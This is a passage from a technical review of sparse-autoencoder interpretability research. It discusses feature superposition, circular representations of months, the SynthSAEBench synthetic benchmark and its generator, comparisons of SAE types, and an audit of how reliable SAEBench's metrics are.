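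Prieto and colleagues say that a feature is in linear superposition if its direction overlaps with another feature's and a decoder without a ReLU can still recover it. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, where R² is the share of a feature's variation that the reconstruction captures. This doesn't show that the months depend on one another. Few directions in a trained network are exactly perpendicular, so a month with almost a whole dimension to itself would also meet the definition. The circle in the learned directions is better evidence that the months share directions.

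Rarer words provide the clearest evidence that interference helps. The network reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames with an R² above 0.5 on ordinary samples, but near zero when each was the only word in the input. The other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81 percent of the validation samples containing it. They did the same for "Christmas", which benefited from "December", in 81 percent of its samples, and for "mbar", a unit of air pressure that benefited from "barometric", in 100 percent.

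The single-word comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because the network never trained on samples with only one word and its negative offsets suit samples where many words contribute. Even so, related words increase the reconstructed value of "Beatles", whereas interference between independent features would be as likely to harm the reconstruction as to help it.

Prieto and colleagues also counted how many of 10,000 words could be recovered from a network with 800 dimensions, using an R² of 0.5 as the threshold. A linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 needed the ReLU. The remaining 5,400 or so presumably missed the threshold either way. Linear recovery therefore worked for only about 5% of the words, and some of those probably have nearly a dimension to themselves. But a word that needs the ReLU can still benefit from interference, so the count doesn't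 measure how common helpful interference is.

A network can arrange feature directions by meaning without storing each feature accurately. With only 200 dimensions, words about medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed separate groups within a larger science cluster, although the network reconstructed many of them poorly. Even words with an R² below 0.3 clustered by meaning. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, as their argument about squared length predicts.

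### How far this carries over to language models

The bag-of-words data have real correlations, but words are only proxies for features. A text can be about something it never names, and a language model can distinguish the month of May from the verb "may".

The 20-line window also strengthens the effect. Prieto and colleagues found that with longer windows, fewer components were needed to explain 95 percent of the variation, and the network's reconstructions were easier to reproduce linearly. Co-occurrence in such a window, as in Li and colleagues' 256-token blocks, mostly reflects a shared topic and is a poor guide to single tokens.

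Two replications address narrower concerns. In the first, a network trained on 10-line windows of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, arranged the days of the week in a circle. In the second, a two-layer transformer, the kind of network behind language models, learned semantic clusters and a circle of months. But the transformer was trained to list which words had appeared so far, which is almost the bag-of-words task, rather than to predict the next word.

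*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that related features in full-sized models align instead of staying nearly perpendicular, though only for a fairly small set of semantic features with human ratings. Shared directions of this kind could also explain part of the link that Li and colleagues found between latents firing together and pointing in similar directions.

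### Circles without correlation

Circles can also form without correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. Each pair of numbers appeared only once, so no two numbers were correlated, yet the network still arranged them in circles. It had learned the sines and cosines of angles corresponding to the numbers and used them to do the addition.

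They call such features value-coding because the position along a direction encodes a quantity. A presence-coding feature indicates only whether something is there. Their second example was a network that learned facts about the relative positions of the 1,000 largest US cities, such as Seattle being north-west of Denver. A linear probe trained on some of the cities' vectors predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98.

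They then tested whether the networks relied on these values:

| Part of the representation kept | City directions, accuracy | Modular addition, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding directions | 93% | 94% |
| Everything except those directions | 22% | 3% |

These circles and maps exist because the task requires them. Prieto and colleagues suggest telling the two kinds of arrangement apart by checking whether an arrangement matches the way the features fire together. This works in their examples, but the arrangement of the months in a language model could easily be both kinds. The months co-occur in calendar order, and a model also needs their order to work out which month comes five months after November.

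### Where the circle of months comes from

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) later derived the circle from how often words occur together, in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They observed that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them. They proved that if it depends only on that time, the principal components of the months' word vectors in a simple embedding model are sine and cosine waves over the year. The slowest waves usually have the largest amplitude, so the first two components form a circle, and faster waves add ripples. The vectors for months in large language models have a similar shape.

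They then erased every co-occurrence between two months from the table of word statistics and recomputed the vectors. With a vocabulary of 25,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because their co-occurrences with other words preserved it. For example, "ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" does the reverse. A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but number words were not.

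This weakens the test that Prieto and colleagues propose, because features can form a circle that comes from correlations without being directly correlated with one another. A generator that only specified how 12 month features co-occur would also leave out most of what produces the circle in text. A more faithful generator would draw a time of year for each sample and let it affect the probability of every seasonal feature.

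Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the theory to other symmetries. In 371 Bach chorales, transposing two chords by the same amount has little effect on how often they occur near each other. From this they predicted that the chord vectors would form the circle of fifths from music theory, and the predicted and actual vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.98. Both groups proved their results for word-embedding models, which learn only from pairs of words. They also found matching shapes in language models, but did not show that these shapes have the same cause.

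### The geometry that each SAE assumes

A method for finding features can fail on such arrangements even if it is trained correctly. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out which arrangements suit each type of SAE by looking at the region of activation space where a latent fires.

| SAE type | Where a latent fires | What the concepts must be like |
|---|---|---|
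| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| TopK | In a range of angles | Concepts differ in angle and all need the same number of latents |
| SpaDE | Near a learned point | Concepts lie at different distances from such points |

SpaDE is their own design. It measures the distance from the activation to each of a set of learned points and turns the distances into latent values that add up to 1, most of which are zero.

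The circle of months illustrates the first row. If every month has the same strength, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other 11. But if January fires at 80 percent of full strength while the others stay at full strength, it falls inside the shape they form. This is because the midpoint between December and February lies in January's direction, at 87 percent of the full-strength distance from the centre. No straight line can then separate January from the other months, although its angle still identifies it.

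Hindupur and colleagues tested the table with clusters of points standing for concepts. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had a latent with a perfect F1 score of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but no latent scored above about 0.5 for a cluster that a line could not separate. SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters, and TopK did fairly poorly on both. In another test, five clusters varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, respectively. The TopK SAE used the same number of latents for every cluster and reconstructed a cluster well only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension.

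These tests favour SpaDE because it assumes compact clusters. They also use mutually exclusive concepts, so each activation belongs to only one cluster. Nested concepts such as "animal" and "dog" are not mutually exclusive, since every input with a dog also has an animal. December and Christmas can also occur together.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* describes a related choice between treating concepts as directions and as points. A few latents can span the plane that contains a circle, or many can each mark one place on it. For the months, the first approach represents the time of year, and the second gives a list of 12 features. Scoring an SAE by how well its latents match 12 planted directions assumes that the list is correct. The survey similarly notes that a method designed to find separate directions may count the merging of correlated features as a failure, even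 when it helps the network reconstruct its input. Prieto and colleagues propose the bag-of-words network as a benchmark for SAEs because its learned word directions are known and, unlike random directions, reflect how the words occur together.

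## Large synthetic datasets with correlation, hierarchy and unequal frequencies

Features in a language model are presumably correlated, nested and unequal in frequency, so a few researchers have built larger datasets that combine these properties. Marks and colleagues tried this in 2024 with their 512 features in 12 groups. They trained two TopK SAEs on 100 million samples and found that latents shared by both SAEs were more likely to match a planted feature. In some runs, however, about 15 latents in each SAE closely matched latents in the other but resembled no planted feature. Marks and colleagues did not repeat the test with ungrouped features, so it is unclear whether the groups caused these false matches.

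Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with 16,384 planted features. Everyone who uses it trains on samples from the same generator, so their results should be comparable.

### How the generator makes a sample

The generator first decides which features fire. It draws a Gaussian number gᵢ for each feature and activates the feature if gᵢ exceeds the threshold

τᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ)

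where pᵢ is the feature's target firing rate and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A feature with a target of 1 percent, for example, needs a draw above 2.33. If the Gaussians are correlated, so are the firings, but each feature still fires at its own rate.

A full correlation table for 16,384 features would have 268 million entries. The generator avoids this by building every gᵢ from a few random numbers that all the features share:

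gᵢ = Fᵢ₁ε₁ + … + Fᵢᵣεᵣ + √δᵢ ηᵢ

Here ε₁ to εᵣ are the shared numbers, r is the rank, ηᵢ is specific to feature i, and δᵢ keeps the variance of gᵢ at 1. Two features with similar weights F tend to fire together. The weights are drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation s, called the correlation scale in the benchmark.

The generator then draws each active feature's strength from another Gaussian and sets negative values to zero. It works down the trees from the roots, deactivating any child whose parent is inactive and keeping one sibling at random if several exclusive siblings are active. It also multiplies a child's strength by its parent's strength divided by the parent's mean, so a stronger "animal" feature makes an active "dog" feature stronger. Finally, it sums the feature directions, weighted by strength, and adds a constant offset.

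These rules would make children too rare if the generator sampled them at their target rates, so it samples them more often:

sampling probability = (p/P) × (1 + S/P), up to a maximum of 1

where p is the child's target rate, P is its parent's, and S is the sum of its exclusive siblings' target rates. Dividing p by P makes up for samples without the parent, and the bracket makes up for samples in which a sibling wins.

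Suppose "animal" has a target rate of 20 percent and four exclusive children at 4 percent each. The sampling probability for "dog" is 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32. One sample might go as follows, with "French" as an unrelated feature at 1 percent:

| Feature | Threshold | Gaussian draw | Sampled strength | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.84 | 1.10 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Dog | 0.47 | 0.90 | 4.6 | 5.06 |
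| Cat | 0.47 | 0.60 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Bird | 0.47 | −0.30 | | 0 |
| Horse | 0.47 | 0.10 | | 0 |
| French | 2.33 | 1.50 | | 0 |

"Dog" and "cat" both passed their thresholds, and the random choice removed "cat". The mean strength of "animal" is 5, so the strength of "dog" was multiplied by 5.5/5. If the draw for "animal" had been 0.70, the generator would have silenced "dog" as well. Over many samples, "dog" fires 3.9 percent of the time, which is close to its target. Without the correction, it would fire less than 1 percent of the time.

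### The standard settings

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Features and dimensions | 16,384 in 768 |
| Directions | Random, then pushed slightly apart |
| Target firing rates | From 40% to 0.05%, with a Zipf exponent of 0.5 |
| Mean strengths | From 5.0 for the most frequent feature to 4.0 for the rarest |
| Hierarchy | 128 trees, four exclusive children per parent, three levels below the root |
| Correlation | Rank 25, scale 0.1 |
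| Average number of active features | 34 |

The trees contain 10,880 features, and the other 5,504 have no parent or children. The 128 roots are the most frequent features, followed by their children, then their grandchildren. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents because they expect any SAE for a language model to have fewer latents than the model has features. About 25 of the 34 active features are among the 4,096 most frequent ones.

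The correction for lost firings can't work throughout these trees. In much of the forest, a child's target rate is about 40 percent of its parent's, so four mutually exclusive children could meet their targets only if the parent fired 1.6 times as often as it does. The target rates add up to about 59 active features per sample, far more than the actual 34. The generator compensates as much as it can by sampling these children with probabilities above 80 percent, so a parent in the middle of a tree almost never fires without one of its children. A typical sample has about eight branches, most of them running from root to tip, plus four or five features from outside the trees.

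In this hierarchy, a parent feature such as "animal" nearly always fires with a more specific child, whereas text often mentions an animal without giving the species. The children can therefore take over almost all of a parent's firings. Scaling a child's strength by its parent's also keeps their ratio steadier, so one merged latent can reconstruct both more accurately. Both design choices strengthen the incentive for absorption.

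### Recovery by five SAE types

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples each, which takes about 20 minutes on one high-end GPU. They used five random seeds per setting.

| SAE type | F1 at L0 25 | F1 at L0 20 | MCC at L0 25 | MCC at L0 20 | Explained variance at L0 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 78% |
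| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 79% |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 80% |
| L1 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 77% |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 84% |

Matryoshka SAEs did best, with the highest peak F1 (about 0.88). Their lead in F1 shrank from 0.15 at an L0 of 25 to about 0.04 at an L0 of 20, where BatchTopK had a slightly higher MCC (0.753 against 0.746). The gap at one fixed L0 overstates the practical difference, because someone choosing between SAEs can pick the best L0 for each type.

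The benchmark also suits the Matryoshka SAE in a way that may not hold elsewhere. The SAE's first prefix has 128 latents, exactly the number of roots, and the roots are the most frequent features. Bussmann and colleagues' toy trees also placed general features first, but here the number matches too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also gave this SAE a new rule for reviving inactive latents, which improved its results on the benchmark, especially at low L0.

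No SAE came close to a supervised probe. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, using 2 million activations with the true firings as labels. The average F1 was 0.974. A linear readout can therefore detect these features almost perfectly despite superposition, so the SAEs' lower scores are not due to information missing from the activations. Because the probes had labels and a separately tuned threshold for each feature, their score is a ceiling for the SAEs rather than a fair comparison.

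Part of the gap arises because the SAE has too few latents. An SAE with the exact directions and strengths of the 4,096 most frequent features would leave out about 9 of the 34 active features. By a rough calculation from the standard settings, it would explain about 77 percent of the variance. The trained BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matching Pursuit SAEs all explained more. Training for reconstruction thus rewards SAEs for moving away from the true features, as it did in the small experiments on hedging.

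### Matching Pursuit SAEs

An ordinary SAE selects all its latents in one step. A Matching Pursuit SAE, the design proposed in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, selects them one at a time and has no separate encoder. It starts with the activation as the residual r, the part still to be explained. At each step it finds the decoder direction w with the largest dot product with r, activates that latent, and subtracts its contribution:

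r ← r − (w · r)w

After k steps, training minimises the squared length of whatever remains.

For example, let the activation be (3, 2), the sum of two perpendicular features with strengths 3 and 2. Suppose the dictionary contains both true directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a blend of them, (0.8, 0.6). The dot products are 3, 2 and 3.6, so the SAE picks the blend. The residual is then (0.12, −0.16), and the squared error has fallen from 13 to 0.04 even though neither feature's own latent has fired.

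Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction and the worst F1 on SynthSAEBench, even though choosing latents in sequence should help with nested features, because subtracting "animal" makes what is specific to "dog" easier to see. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. With fewer dimensions, and so more interference, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but their MCC and F1 fell, while the other SAEs explained less of the variance.

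Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that these SAEs overfit the overlaps between features. A better description is that a flexible selection procedure can reconstruct activations from almost any large dictionary. Overfitting usually means memorising the training samples, and here the generator can supply new ones without limit. By my estimate, choosing 25 of 4,096 random directions in this way would explain more than half of the variance in 256 dimensions, compared with about 30 percent in 768 dimensions and 15 percent in 1,536. With fewer dimensions, reconstruction therefore depends less on the SAE learning the true features.

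Their wider suggestion that more expressive encoders easily overfit needs qualifying. ConSDL also chooses latents by a flexible search, yet it recovered nearly all of Choi and colleagues' planted features, so such a search is not harmful in itself, at least when the features are independent.

### Changing one setting at a time

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated the comparison with other settings, keeping the SAEs' L0 at 25 unless they changed the number of active features.

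| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation scale from 0 to 0.25 | Explained variance rises for most types, F1 falls slightly, MCC is mixed |
| Correlation rank from 1 to 100 | Almost no effect |
| All firing rates multiplied by a common factor | Same overall pattern |
| Standard deviation of strengths from 0.5 to 10 | F1 and explained variance fall, MCC rises, L1 has the best MCC at the high end |
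| Trees with two children per parent and six levels below the root | Same overall pattern |

In general, Matryoshka SAEs remained best at recovery and Matching Pursuit SAEs at reconstruction. L1's success with highly variable strengths is an exception that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cannot explain. They suggest that superposition and hierarchy matter more than the added correlation, which would explain why the correlation had little effect.

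The correlations in this test were weaker than its settings imply, however. The correlation between two features' Gaussians is typically about s²√r, where s is the scale and r is the rank. A scale of 0.25 and a rank of 25 would give 0.31, but the shared numbers would then contribute more variance than a feature's Gaussian can have in total. When that happens, the generator shrinks all the weights until every feature is within the limit. By my calculation, this limits the scale to about 0.13 and the typical correlation to about 0.08. The test never reached the correlations of 0.4 that damaged SAEs in the five-feature experiment.

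The same formula shows that the rank test also changed the strength of the correlations, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say it did not. At their scale of 0.075, the typical correlation rises from 0.006 at rank 1 to 0.056 at rank 100. The SAEs hardly changed because even the larger value is small.

More importantly, none of these tests isolates the effect of hierarchy or of unequal frequency. The frequency test makes every feature rarer or more common by the same factor, so the frequencies stay just as unequal. The hierarchy test replaces one forest with another and keeps the 128 roots that match the Matryoshka SAE's first prefix. The software could easily generate a version without trees or with equal frequencies. Until someone trains the same SAEs on those versions, we can't tell from the benchmark how much of the SAEs' failure would be missed using the usual toy recipe.

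### How realistic the data are

With the standard rank of 25 and scale of 0.1, the typical correlation between two Gaussians is only about 0.05. The effect of this correlation on joint firing depends on how often the features fire. Two features that each fire on 1 percent of samples would fire together about 1.4 times as often as expected by chance if the correlation is +0.05, and about 0.7 times as often if it is −0.05. Nesting, by comparison, can raise joint firing to 20 times the chance rate.

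The size of these correlations is not unreasonable, since Nava and Wyart's ratio for a word and its parent category was only about 1.8. The pattern is less convincing because the random weights make "dog" as likely to correlate negatively with "leash" as positively, and give nearly every pair of features some weak correlation. Real concepts share topics and situations, which would produce groups of strongly related features. Clarke and colleagues found such clusters among SAE latents.

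The frequencies are unequal but lack a long tail. The rarest features have a base rate of 1 in 2,000, about the same as the average latent in the widest GPT2-Small SAE that Clarke and colleagues studied. In 200 million training samples, each of these features appears about 100,000 times. The rarest feature in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data fired about 3 times in a million. Good results on SynthSAEBench are therefore little evidence that an SAE can find a concept as rare as a particular London borough.

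The feature directions are also random apart from the slight push away from one another, so "dog" and "cat" are no closer than any other two features, unlike related words in Prieto and colleagues' networks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the amount of overlap more carefully. The average feature's closest neighbour has a cosine similarity of about 0.15. They calculate that a billion random features would have the same average in about 2,000 dimensions, roughly the size of Gemma-2-2b's activations.

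They acknowledge most of these problems. They say that nobody knows the right number of features or the right levels of correlation, hierarchy and superposition, and they warn of "unknown unknowns" that no designer has thought to include. Their main evidence for realism is that the benchmark reproduces four findings from language models:

- Matryoshka SAEs do well on quality tests despite their poorer reconstruction.
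- Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on quality tests.
- SAE latents detect concepts less well than supervised probes.
- Raising L0 increases recall and lowers precision.

The last two results are weak evidence, because almost any dataset would reproduce them. A classifier trained on labels usually beats an unsupervised one, and a detector that fires more often usually catches more true cases and more false ones. The results for Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit are more informative, since they could have come out differently. Karvonen and colleagues found that the Matryoshka advantage on language models was largest on tests of whether an SAE separates concepts. But we would expect Matryoshka to have an advantage on data from a generator with strong hierarchy, so the agreement supports the presence of hierarchy more than any particular setting.

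### A second run with a different ranking

The authors of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues, also trained SAEs on SynthSAEBench. Their ranking looks very different:

| SAE type | MMCS at k = 20 | MMCS at k = 100 | Explained variance at k = 20 | Explained variance at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 | 90% | 95% |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 | 84% | 89% |
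| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 | 80% | 89% |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 | 77% | 84% |

TopK performed best and Matryoshka worst at both settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, so its success does not contradict the original results, but the Matryoshka result needs an explanation.

Some of the apparent conflict comes from the use of different scores. MCC averages over one-to-one pairs, so with 4,096 latents it leaves out three quarters of the planted features. Korznikov and colleagues measure recovery in their main experiments with MMCS, which averages over all planted features. A planted feature without its own latent would have a similarity of about 0.13 with the closest of 4,096 latents by chance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's MCC of 0.75 therefore corresponds to an MMCS of about 0.29, close to the 0.31 and 0.32 that Matryoshka and BatchTopK scored in the second run. BatchTopK's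 small lead over Matryoshka at an L0 of 20 also appears in both runs. Matryoshka's clearest advantage was in F1, which Korznikov and colleagues did not report.

The SAEs almost certainly had different widths too. Korznikov and colleagues say they kept the hyperparameters of their main synthetic experiments, where the SAE had 3,200 latents for 3,200 features. But an SAE with 3,200 or even 4,096 latents could not reach TopK's scores here if the average is over all 16,384 features. With 4,096 perfect latents, MMCS would be about 0.35. If every latent were an equal blend of four features, it would be about 0.5. They most likely matched the width to the number of features again, which would make it 16,384. An SAE that wide has enough latents for every feature, so hedging is unlikely, but there is more opportunity for absorption.

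The L0 values also differ. The correct L0 for an SAE with one latent per feature is 34, so a k of 20 is too low and a k of 100 is nearly three times too high. Absorption could even explain TopK's high score at k = 20. Suppose the SAE had one latent for each complete branch, blending a root with one descendant at each level, and one for each feature outside the trees. Each branch latent would have a similarity of 0.5 with its four features, and the MMCS would be about 0.67. The average sample would need only about 13 of these latents, so 20 would be enough for good reconstruction. TopK's score of 0.644 is close to 0.67. This doesn't prove that TopK learned branches, but MMCS can't rule it out because it only measures directions.

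Training could account for much of the remaining difference. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs for their data, while Korznikov and colleagues do not state how long they trained or which Matryoshka prefixes they used. BatchTopK explained 10 percentage points less of the variance than TopK here at k = 20, which gives some reason to suspect its training. It should reconstruct about as well as TopK, because it has the same limit on active latents but can distribute them more flexibly across samples. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that BatchTopK consistently reconstructs better than TopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b.

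The second run also counts against Korznikov and colleagues' view that TopK succeeded on independent features because the setup was too simple, since TopK again performed best on data with correlation and hierarchy. Either SynthSAEBench still lacks whatever removes TopK's advantage in language models, or something in their synthetic training favours TopK. Training all the SAE types at both widths, with the same procedure and scores, would help to distinguish these explanations, but nobody has reported such a test.

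### Using synthetic data to audit other benchmarks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used SynthSAEBench to check whether SAEBench's scores reflect how good an SAE is. Chanin built synthetic versions of three SAEBench tests and compared their scores with the SAEs' true MCC and F1.

One test is spurious correlation removal (SCR). A probe trained to recognise doctors from examples in which every doctor is a man may rely partly on gender. SCR switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of this bias disappears. A good SAE should score well because it keeps gender and profession in separate latents. In the synthetic version, two features from different trees replace profession and gender.

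Chanin compared 35 SAEs, covering the five types at seven L0 values each, and measured agreement between scores with rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores rank the SAEs in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The correlation between SCR and MCC was +0.65 when SCR switched off 10 latents, but −0.64 when it switched off 500, so SAEs with higher MCC tended to get lower SCR scores at that setting. Chanin also built an artificial SAE with the exact directions and activations of the first 4,096 features. At the usual setting of 10 latents, its SCR score was lower than those of 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because a perfect SAE needs only one or two latents for the unwanted feature, so SCR also switches off several unrelated ones.

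Chanin then changed the firing rates or the variability of the strengths and trained new SAEs:

| Data | Trained SAEs | Agreement of SCR with MCC | Agreement including artificial SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35 | +0.65 | +0.64 |
| Strengths 2.5 times as variable | 5 | +0.90 | +0.64 |
| Firing rates halved | 5 | +0.30 | +0.55 |
| Firing rates 1.5 times as high | 5 | −0.10 | +0.13 |

The swing from +0.90 to −0.10 suggests that whether SCR works depends on details of the data that nobody knows for a language model. Chanin argues that the swing is too large to be noise from the choice of tasks. But a rank correlation over five SAEs is very noisy, since the correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5. Each altered dataset also had only one set of randomly chosen tasks. The change of sign among the 35 SAEs is much stronger evidence against SCR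 than the swing.

The other two tests differed in how well they agreed with MCC. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether switching off the latents for one category harms that category's probe more than the probes for its siblings. At the usual setting, its agreement with MCC was −0.03 for features that the SAE was wide enough to cover. Sparse probing agreed with MCC at +0.48 to +0.87 on comparable features, depending on the task and the number of latents, but it did not distinguish well between good SAEs. With 16 latents, nearly all of them detected single features with more than 99 percent accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

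Chanin also followed four SAEs through training on a real language model, Gemma-2-2b. With 500 latents switched off, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, which would imply that the SAEs were better near the start. This makes it more plausible that the synthetic failures reflect real faults in the tests rather than unrealistic data. It also weakens one of the four findings used to support SynthSAEBench's realism, since SCR and TPP are among the tests of concept separation on which Matryoshka SAEs did better.

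### What failure on synthetic data proves

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend the benchmark as a minimum requirement. If an SAE can't recover sparse linear features under controlled conditions, they write, "there's little reason to expect it to work on a real model". On this view, the data don't need to be fully realistic, because the benchmark is only meant to show which methods are worth testing on language models. Failure counts against a method because the problem should have been easy.

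This argument requires the synthetic problem to be easier than the real one in every way that matters. It is easier in that all the features are linear directions, none are very rare, and training data are unlimited. But it may be harder in other ways, because parents that almost never fire without a child make absorption more rewarding, and related features have no similarity in direction that an SAE could use. A method can do worse on simpler data than on more realistic data, as BatchTopK did on independent features in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments.

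Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that no SAE recovers the features perfectly even though all of them are linear, and conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training rather than the assumption of linear features. The results show that SAEs can fail when that assumption holds, but not that the same cause explains failures in language models, where the assumption could also be wrong. Perfect recovery was also unlikely, because training favors blending features when an SAE has too few latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and see the goal as finding a training method that avoids blending.

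How realistic the data must be depends on the claim. One counterexample is enough to refute the idea that good reconstruction guarantees good features, and the Matching Pursuit SAEs provide one whatever the right correlation or frequency settings are. The audit's artificial SAE likewise refutes the idea that a perfect dictionary must get the best SCR score. But a claim that one type of SAE is better than another requires the ranking to hold across the range of settings that could plausibly describe a language model, and the results for Matryoshka SAEs already depend on the L0 and on which score is used. The small differences between random seeds don't show that a ranking would hold across these settings, because every seed uses the same assumptions about the features.
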